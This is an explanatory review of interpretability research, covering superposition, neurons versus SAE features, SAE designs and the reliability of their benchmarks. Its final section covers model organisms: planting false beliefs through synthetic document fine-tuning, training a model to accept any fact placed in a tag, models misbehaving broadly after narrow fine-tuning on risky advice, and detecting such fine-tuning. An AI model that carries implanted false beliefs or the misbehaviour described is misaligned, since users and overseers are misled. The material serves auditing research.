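The case of two equally important features and one dimension shows why. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The network can store one feature and always output the average, p/2, for the other, which gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store the second feature as the negative of the first, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU then recovers both features perfectly unless both are active. That happens with probability p² and costs 1/3 on average, so the expected error is p²/3. Overlap is better when

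p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, or p < 4/7

At p = 0.05, overlap adds about a nineteenth as much error as dropping a feature. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, overlap produces less error than dropping it only when p is below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues compared the same arrangements and found, both in their calculations and in trained networks, that the best one changes abruptly as the features' rarity and importance vary.

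### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, it arranged them as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If all directions have length 1, the readings along them, before the offset and the ReLU, are as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
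| Angle | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| Only A is present | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Only B and E are present | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

When only A is present, the ReLU removes the negative readings. The trained network reduces the two readings of 0.31 with a slightly negative offset, and lengthens its directions to compensate for the resulting drop in A's reading. When B and E are both present, A has the strongest reading even though it is absent. Only 2.3% of inputs contain two or more features, so these mistakes add little to the loss.

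They matter more to someone interpreting the network. A probe along A would falsely detect A. Ablation can mislead too. If only C is present, removing everything that lies along A also removes about 65% of the reading for C, so A seems to matter on an input where it is absent. In a Tracr model, whose variables lie at right angles, the same test would remove nothing. A method that reads or deletes one direction at a time can therefore work on compiled models but fail when features overlap.

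The pentagon illustrates this failure but does not predict how large it would be in a language model. With thousands of dimensions, any two directions can overlap far less, although there are many more pairs. Real features also differ in importance and often occur together. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such tidy shapes were partly specific to their toy model.

### Are neurons really mixtures?

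A language model could have superposition in its MLP neurons, in its residual stream, or in both. The two differ because an MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. This makes the neurons what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, at least in theory, because one could rotate it, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

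The standard evidence for superposition is that individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer whose median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project in the same year found that about 1.7% of the neurons it examined were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers stopped using neurons as units of analysis.

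Some of the trouble may have come from measuring an MLP's output instead of its neurons. An MLP computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the coordinates of this output vector, which are not privileged. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has", circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With a better gradient method as well, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which made neuron circuits about as small as circuits of SAE features.

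This shows that few neurons matter for a simple grammatical choice, but not that each one has a single meaning. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, argues for that further claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

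Cammarata thinks that many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's function broadens during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call them unrelated. The 90% figure depends on the threshold below which the auditor ignores activations, and on what counts as one function. Cammarata presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

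*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so if that vector combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it fired.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" in response to two unrelated kinds of prompt, those about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and those about who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. Knowing that the neuron fired is therefore not enough to tell which subject the text is about, which limits the use of neurons for monitoring a model's inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled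 examples, but they steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods.

### More neurons in larger models

Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but the detailed evidence so far comes from a smaller model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations among its expert neurons raised the loss by only 2.9%. Using neuron descriptions written by AI agents, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons really are polysemantic.

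*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous forum author inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest, with 27 billion parameters, needed 21.5%. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger model has many more neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models. Tigges and colleagues had left a shared expert untouched in the model they tested. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share kept under Tigges and colleagues' rule rose from about 8% to 18%.

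These numbers are compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons because that circuit only has to choose between two forms of a verb, while keeping the loss almost unchanged requires preserving all the model's predictions. A researcher might therefore understand each neuron in a frontier model and still be unable to follow the computation for one token by hand, because far too many neurons are involved.

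### Overlap in the residual stream

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the neuron findings with the older theory. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise and partly because the residual stream needs compression much more.

The relative sizes of the MLP layers and the residual stream support this view. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, and every neuron writes along its own vector into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That makes 112 vectors per dimension. At most 4,096 of them can be at right angles to one another, so some must overlap, though many may represent similar things.

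Because features overlap in the residual stream, even a researcher who knows every feature can find accidental connections between components. One can measure how two components are connected by taking the dot product of the vector the first writes and the direction the second reads, which Anthropic calls a virtual weight. In the pentagon, a component that writes A and one that reads C have a virtual weight of −0.81, even if A and C are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied such accidental connections in a network where they knew the intended circuit. They found that a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to that circuit.

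Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the idea to a trained one-layer transformer. They scored each virtual weight by how strongly it affected the output and whether the effect was helpful. Evidence from larger models is more limited. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic had found that many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens, and suggested that these weights were interference, but had no further evidence.

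Given the neuron results, an MLP neuron with one clear job, as in a compiled transformer, looks less artificial than it did in 2023. But the results don't make Tracr's residual stream much more realistic, because it keeps features in orthogonal directions and a large model has too few dimensions to do that. They also give no reason to use fewer features per dimension in the synthetic activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use to test SAEs, which have about 21, because those activations imitate a residual stream, not a layer of neurons.

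### Features that split, merge or form rings

SAEs are designed to separate overlapping features, but they introduce other problems. One is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides a broad feature, such as French text, into several narrow ones, such as French news and French recipes. Bricken and colleagues saw this even in a one-layer transformer. Splitting makes it hard to know how many features a model has, because the number depends on the size of the SAE.

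Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one direction for words that start with S and another for "snake". Since "snake" starts with S, a faithful description would use both directions. But an SAE can learn a single "snake" direction equal to the sum of the two, and leave "starts with S" off for that word. The reconstruction is just as good and uses one direction instead of two, so the sparsity penalty is lower. The "starts with S" feature then looks correct on most words but stays off for some that start with S. Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters.

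Absorption makes single SAE features unreliable as detectors, and Arora and colleagues cite both absorption and splitting as reasons to work with neurons. In a toy model with independent features, no feature implies another, so absorption gives an SAE no advantage. Researchers can only observe the problem in a testbed that includes features that depend on each other.

Some features also need more than one direction. Besides the circles for numbers in the previous section, Engels and colleagues found rings for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Seven evenly spaced days are about 51 degrees apart, so a reading along Monday's direction gives 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and telling them apart requires a second direction. An SAE can reconstruct the ring by combining several of its columns, but no single column then represents the feature.

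A probe with two directions can still read such a ring. A more serious problem is that SAEs and steering methods usually assume that a larger multiple of a vector means more of the same feature, and that adding two vectors combines their features. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found counterexamples to both assumptions. Hewitt trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours, including writing with negative sentiment, when added to a language model's activations at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each produced a different behaviour, but their sum produced an unrelated third one.

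Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, so the model may never produce similar activations on ordinary text. Hewitt replies that vectors taken from SAEs or from averages are not clearly more natural. The experiments are a good reason to test a steering vector at every strength someone plans to use, but they are weaker evidence about how models normally store concepts. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

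### Activations of unusual size

In 2024 Sun and colleagues described massive activations, single values in the residual stream that can be 100,000 times larger than the others and hardly change from one input to the next. In Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, setting a few of these values to zero destroyed performance, while setting them to their averages made almost no difference. An interchange intervention would probably also show no effect, since it would replace one huge value with another of about the same size. As with the position signal in the x-counting program, whether a component seems to matter depends on the type of ablation.

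Massive activations often occur together with attention sinks, positions that receive a large share of attention but contribute little information. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to attend to something, often the first token. A researcher who uses attention patterns to trace information flow will therefore overestimate how much information comes from these positions.

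Caples and Neuhaus discuss a related phenomenon, outlier channels, where a whole dimension of the stream has an unusual scale. Theories of the transformer give no reason for one dimension to matter more than another. Anthropic researchers had earlier ruled out several causes and hypothesised that the Adam optimiser, a common training algorithm, creates outlier channels by normalising each channel separately. Tracr models can't acquire them this way because their weights are compiled without an optimiser. Outlier channels can distort any method that minimises squared error. If one channel is 100 times larger than the others, the same percentage error there adds 10,000 times as much to the total, so an SAE could score well while reconstructing the other channels badly.

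### Weight-sparse transformers and their bridges

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models more like the testbeds. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream.

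They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers and used mean ablation to find the smallest circuit for each task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

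Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. A second head uses an attention sink as a threshold, so that it predicts two brackets only if the average is high enough to draw attention away from the sink. Because the signal is averaged, a nested list with two open brackets in 20 tokens gives the same value as a flat list with one in ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long nested lists would cause the model to make errors, and they did. Dense models of similar capability also failed on these lists, which suggests that they average too, though they could be failing for another reason.

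Gao and colleagues tested the connection to dense models more directly by training a sparse model with bridges to an existing four-layer dense model. The bridges are pairs of learned maps placed before every attention and MLP layer. One map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back. During training, they also switched between the two models partway through a computation and trained the final output to be close to the dense model's.

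They then changed a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark rose steeply. Doing the same with a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly. These results cover two channels in small models, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary.

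A method that works on a sparse model may fail on a dense one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested an automatic procedure for explaining single weights. The procedure could explain up to 20–30% of the non-zero weights with a large effect on the loss in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense models, including Pythia-70M.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think interpreting a whole frontier model this way is infeasible. They propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and looking for circuit patterns that recur in larger models. Alternatively, they suggest training a bridge to a frontier model only on a narrow set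 of inputs, such as those involving deception.

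## Sparse autoencoders ranked on synthetic features and on language models

In February 2026, two teams published tests of largely the same SAE designs on synthetic activations. One team found that the Matryoshka SAE recovered features best, while the other found that it was among the designs that failed.

### How the designs differ

An SAE turns an activation x into a mostly zero list f and reconstructs it as x̂ = Df + b. Researchers call each entry of f, together with its column of D, a latent, and they call the number of latents active on an input L0. Several designs differ mainly in how they keep L0 low:

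- The standard SAE sets negative entries of f to zero, and its training loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the rest.
- TopK keeps the k largest entries for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest entries across a batch of B inputs, so some inputs get more than k and others fewer.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets entries below it to zero. A penalty during training controls how many pass.

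Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two inputs, one with entries 9, 8 and 7 and the other with 5, 2 and 1. TopK keeps 9 and 8 for the first input and 5 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 9, 8, 7 and 5.

A Matryoshka SAE usually selects latents as BatchTopK does but has a different loss:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over several values of m

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, with m = 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. The first 128 latents are therefore trained to reconstruct every input on their own, so they tend to learn common, general features. This should reduce absorption, because if "starts with S" is among the first 128 latents and "snake" is not, turning "starts with S" off for the word "snake" makes the 128-latent reconstruction worse.

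Matching Pursuit has no encoder. It starts with the remainder r = x, finds the column dⱼ with the largest dot product with r, and updates

fⱼ ← fⱼ + dⱼ·r, r ← r − (dⱼ·r)dⱼ

It repeats this k times, so each choice depends on what earlier choices have already explained. The other designs compute all entries at once.

### Features arranged in trees

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench depend on one another. They placed 10,880 of them in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. "Golden retriever", for example, would come under "dog", and "dog" under "animal". They also added weak random correlations between features. The most common features are active in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%. On average, 34 features are active per sample.

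They trained five designs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples at L0 values from 15 to 45. They used fewer latents than features because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. They measured the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, and they measured how well the latents recover the true features in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averages the absolute cosine similarities. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

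Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, although they reconstructed activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs scored about the same as each other, and below Matryoshka on recovery. Simple supervised probes reached 0.97 on the same activations, so the features were readable but the SAEs had failed to isolate them.

Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but recovered features badly. The pentagon of features in the previous section shows how this can happen. When B and E are both present, their sum points exactly along A. Matching Pursuit would pick A first, with a strength of 0.62, and reconstruct the input perfectly even though A was absent. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its feature recovery got worse.

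Matryoshka's lead on recovery and Matching Pursuit's lead on reconstruction mostly persisted across changes in how often features were active, how strongly they correlated and how deep the trees were. The main exception was that the standard SAE had the highest MCC when features varied widely in strength.

### TopK ahead on simpler data

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, with no trees. Their SAEs had one latent per true feature and an L0 of 20, which matched the average number of active features. For each true feature, they found the latent with the highest cosine similarity to it.

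When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka found almost none, but these three designs explained about 67% of the variance. When feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of samples down to 0.0003%, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features in that setting, while the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

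Korznikov and colleagues then trained the same four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK again came first and Matryoshka last.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The results conflict on whether Matryoshka recovers features better or worse than BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so their results cannot contradict its lead.

The simpler data has no hierarchy for Matryoshka to exploit. Many of its features are also very rare, and in the setting with varied frequencies, about half are active less often than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench. The difference in width also matters because Korznikov and colleagues counted every true feature that an SAE missed, whereas in the original SynthSAEBench test, an SAE with 4,096 latents could ignore three-quarters of the features and still have a perfect MCC.

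These differences in the data cannot explain why the order also changed on SynthSAEBench itself. Sparsity alone cannot either, since Korznikov and colleagues ran one version at an L0 of 20, which is within the original range. Their measure there was mean maximum cosine similarity:

| | L0 = 20 | L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
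| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

This measure is more lenient than MCC because several features can share one best match, so it should give higher scores for the same SAEs. Yet most of these scores are low compared with those in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, where Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs with the recommended SynthSAEBench settings and got MCC values from 0.56 to 0.79. Width may account for some of the gap. Korznikov and colleagues state only that they kept the settings of their earlier test, which could mean 3,200 latents or one for each of the 16,384 features. If they used one per feature, the average would include thousands of rare features that the narrower SAEs could leave out.

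Training may account for more of the difference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's starting threshold for synthetic data and added a loss to Matryoshka that revives latents that have stopped activating. The added loss improved recovery, especially at low L0. Korznikov and colleagues mention no such adjustments.

The gap between TopK and BatchTopK also suggests a training problem. BatchTopK has the looser constraint, so a well-trained BatchTopK SAE should reconstruct about as well as TopK or better. On SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 20, Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 90% for TopK. They attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves training less room to find an alternative set of directions. Their explanation fits their varied-frequency data better than a training problem does, because all four designs reconstructed that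 data equally well. Deciding between the two explanations would require training all the designs with the same code and scoring them with both measures.

### The order on language models

For a comparison on real activations, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They used eight metrics:

- Reconstruction: how well the language model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x.
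- Automated interpretability: whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict which new texts activate it.
- Sparse probing: how well one or a few latents classify texts, for example by sentiment.
- Absorption: how often a latent for a first letter fails on words that it should cover.
- RAVEL: whether editing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but leave others alone, such as the language people speak there.
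- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): whether removing a few latents for gender stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): whether removing the latents for one class damages only that class's classifier.
- Unlearning: whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology without harming other abilities.

For L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka ranked first on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. But it ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction at low L0. The table compares these rankings with the synthetic results.

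| | SynthSAEBench, original test: recovery | SynthSAEBench, retest at L0 = 20: similarity | 3,200 features, varied frequencies: recovered | Gemma 2 2B: reconstruction rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | – | 0.64 | 43% | 2 |
| JumpReLU | Middle | 0.44 | 7–9% | 3 |
| BatchTopK | Middle | 0.32 | 7–9% | 1 |
| Matryoshka | Best | 0.31 | 7–9% | 5 |
| Matching Pursuit | Poor | – | – | – |

The original SynthSAEBench ranking resembles the one on Gemma, where Matryoshka also had good features but mediocre reconstruction. SAEBench's comparison did not include Matching Pursuit, but Chanin found in 2025 that on language models it also reconstructed well and scored poorly on SAEBench's other metrics.

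This agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already knew the language model results. They also included trees of features because earlier work had shown that SAEs struggle with hierarchy. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that Matryoshka did not stand out from other designs on another kind of testbed, board games with known ground truth.

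TopK's large lead on synthetic features does not appear in SAEBench, where BatchTopK reconstructs slightly better than TopK. Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's strong synthetic recovery an artefact of their simplified setup, but that does not easily explain why TopK also leads on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated and hierarchical. SAEBench cannot show directly whether TopK recovers more of a language model's features, because nobody knows what those features are.

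### SAEs with random parts

SAEBench's scores are a useful reference only if they measure whether an SAE has learned a model's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B by training SAEs with parts frozen at random values. They froze the encoder in one version and the decoder in another. A third version had a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each column could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

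For BatchTopK on Gemma, the best-scoring frozen versions came close to the fully trained SAE:

| | Fully trained | Frozen versions |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

No single frozen version achieved all four scores. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 and 0.73. Across designs and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

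The soft-frozen SAE could also have learned a good deal about Gemma's features. A decoder column with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, such as that of a true feature. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with a minimum similarity of 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31. The causal editing score fell only to 0.68, and the sparse probing score to 0.64.

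Freezing the decoder is a weak control for sparse probing and automated interpretability, because both metrics use only the encoder's output. When Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a trained SAE, both scores changed by at most 0.001, while the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Freezing the encoder is a stricter control for the two encoder metrics. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder scored 0.64 on sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5, and about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

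Chanin also randomised a whole SAE and matched its L0 to that of a trained one. The random SAE did worse on all six metrics tested, but still scored 0.74 on sparse probing with five latents, against 0.86 for the trained SAE, and 0.69 on interpretability, against 0.79. The metrics can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, but an SAE can get much of a typical score without learning any features.

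### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and trained TopK SAEs on both the random and the original models.

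In many settings, the latents from random models were about as interpretable as those from trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the largest. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, interpretability fell almost to chance. A random network that gives "dog" the same input vector each time can preserve enough of that vector for a latent to respond to the word, so a description such as "the word dog" is accurate even though the network has learned nothing.

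Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers activated on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they still activated on only one or a few. The interpretability score does not capture this difference, and Heap and colleagues stress that their results do not mean SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

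*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports similar checks on image models. Some metrics dropped sharply when an untrained SAE replaced a trained one, while others barely changed.

### When the reference ranking is noise

A metric can give random SAEs high scores and still rank trained ones correctly, provided that its noise is small compared with the differences between them. Chanin's audit of May 2026 examined this for six SAEBench metrics. Chanin ran each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated how large a difference between two single scores must be to count as reliable:

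smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × standard deviation between runs

The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent. The sparse probing threshold is larger than the gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained and frozen SAEs in the table above. TPP with 50 latents removed had a threshold of 0.083 and an average score of only 0.094.

The TPP and SCR metrics had a worse problem. Chanin tracked four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens, and TPP scores fell for all four when 50 or more latents were removed. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting of 10 latents. If training improves SAEs, as their falling reconstruction error suggests, these metrics partly measure something other than quality.

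Chanin also checked the metrics on SynthSAEBench. Sparse probing generally tracked how well SAEs recovered the true features, but TPP at its standard setting did not. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, SCR's rank correlation with MCC was −0.64. These checks rely on SynthSAEBench being realistic, so they are not independent evidence that its rankings transfer. The findings about noise and decline during training do not depend on synthetic data.

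Researchers often need to compare SAEs that differ only slightly. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka on Gemma 2 2B, each from three random seeds, and calculated 34 scores. For nine of these scores, including SCR at its standard setting, a different variant came first under each seed. If the winners were random, this would happen for about 13 of the 34 scores, so the nine cases are what one would expect from scores that cannot separate such similar SAEs. Only seven scores clearly separated the variants, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error.

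Such noise can make a correct testbed look wrong. Suppose SAE A's true score on some metric is 0.01 better than B's, and each measured score has a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two measured scores then has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028, so B scores higher 36% of the time. In those cases, a synthetic benchmark that correctly ranks A first would appear to be wrong. Agreement would be almost as uninformative as disagreement, because rankings of only two SAEs often match by chance.

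Even with more SAEs, noise limits the correlation between two rankings. If true differences between SAEs account for a share R of the variance in the language model scores, even a perfect testbed would have an expected correlation of only about √R with those scores. In Chanin's four-variant test, differences between variants accounted for about 9% of the variance in SCR at its standard setting, which would limit the correlation to roughly 0.3. A low correlation with such a noisy metric is therefore not evidence that a testbed's ranking fails to transfer.

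The comparison between Matryoshka and the other designs is less affected because the differences are larger. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka-style designs lead by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. For SCR, they mainly removed 20 latents, and at that setting SCR still correlated positively with true recovery in Chanin's synthetic test. When Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two sparsity levels, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar variants.

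Matryoshka's advantage on Gemma is therefore probably real, at least on absorption. But the absorption metric tests only whether latents for first letters work properly. An SAE could do well on it and still miss most of a model's features, so even this result does not strictly contradict Korznikov and colleagues' ranking.

The ranking may also depend on the language model. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka's lead on SCR in Gemma 2 2B did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less clearly. Kimi K3 has more than 1,000 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B, so choosing an SAE design for a frontier model from either synthetic test would be a much larger extrapolation.

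## Behaviours fine-tuned into language models and how natural they are

Researchers know what a tool should find in a model organism, because they planted the behaviour or false fact by fine-tuning. They have no such answer for the language models on which they compare SAE designs. Nearly all of a model organism's training is still natural, and it can be as large as researchers can afford. But the fine-tuning may leave traces that ordinary training would not. A tool could then succeed on model organisms by detecting those traces, and fail on a behaviour that a frontier model acquired in normal training.

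### Recipes for planting a behaviour

The most direct way to fine-tune a behaviour into a model is to train it on example transcripts. To give a model a preference for Italian food, researchers collect chats in which users ask what to cook and an assistant recommends risotto or gnocchi, then train the model to produce the assistant's replies.

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on texts that take the behaviour or fact for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to plant false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. In their version, a language model first writes several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true. It then lists kinds of documents that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, and drafts and revises many examples of each. The researchers fine-tune on 40,000 of these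 documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. They start each synthetic document with a tag, which they exclude from the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, models brought up the planted fact too often when answering unrelated questions. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has used the method quite a bit, with some changes to the standard procedure.

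Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, a chosen one that shows the behaviour and a rejected one that does not. A common algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β[log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability that the model gives a reply, p₀ is the probability before this training, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as p/p₀ for the chosen reply increases relative to p/p₀ for the rejected one. Multiplying both replies' probabilities by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so if the replies differ only in the dish they recommend, the effects of their shared style and subject largely cancel out.

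These recipes normally need a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make one run work for any fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts and put a statement of the relevant fact in a tag before each document, so that the model would later accept any fact placed in that tag. On simple questions about new facts, the original model used the fact without citing the prompt in 9% of answers. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

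Researchers who use any of these recipes know which behaviour they trained into the model, but not the mechanism behind it. They may also have trained in other behaviours without knowing it. For example, fine-tuning on risky financial advice can make a model misbehave in ways unrelated to money.

### Traces of the training on unrelated text

*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes how Slocum wanted to test auditing procedures on models with planted facts, but found the test too easy because the models mentioned the facts in only loosely related situations. An informal check of the activations suggested that a planted fact was present even before anyone asked about it.

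*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) tested this on 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and six had learned to hint at a secret word in a game. The last had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

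The researchers ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through each organism and through the original model. At the middle layer, for each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

δⱼ = average of (h_organism,j − h_original,j)

Changes that depend on the particular text should mostly average out, leaving a constant shift that the organism adds regardless of the input. Minder and colleagues interpret this shift in three ways. The logit lens applies the unembedding to it and shows which words it makes more likely. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt for repeating a word and records which words the model outputs. Steering adds a multiple of the shift to the activations while the organism responds to unrelated requests.

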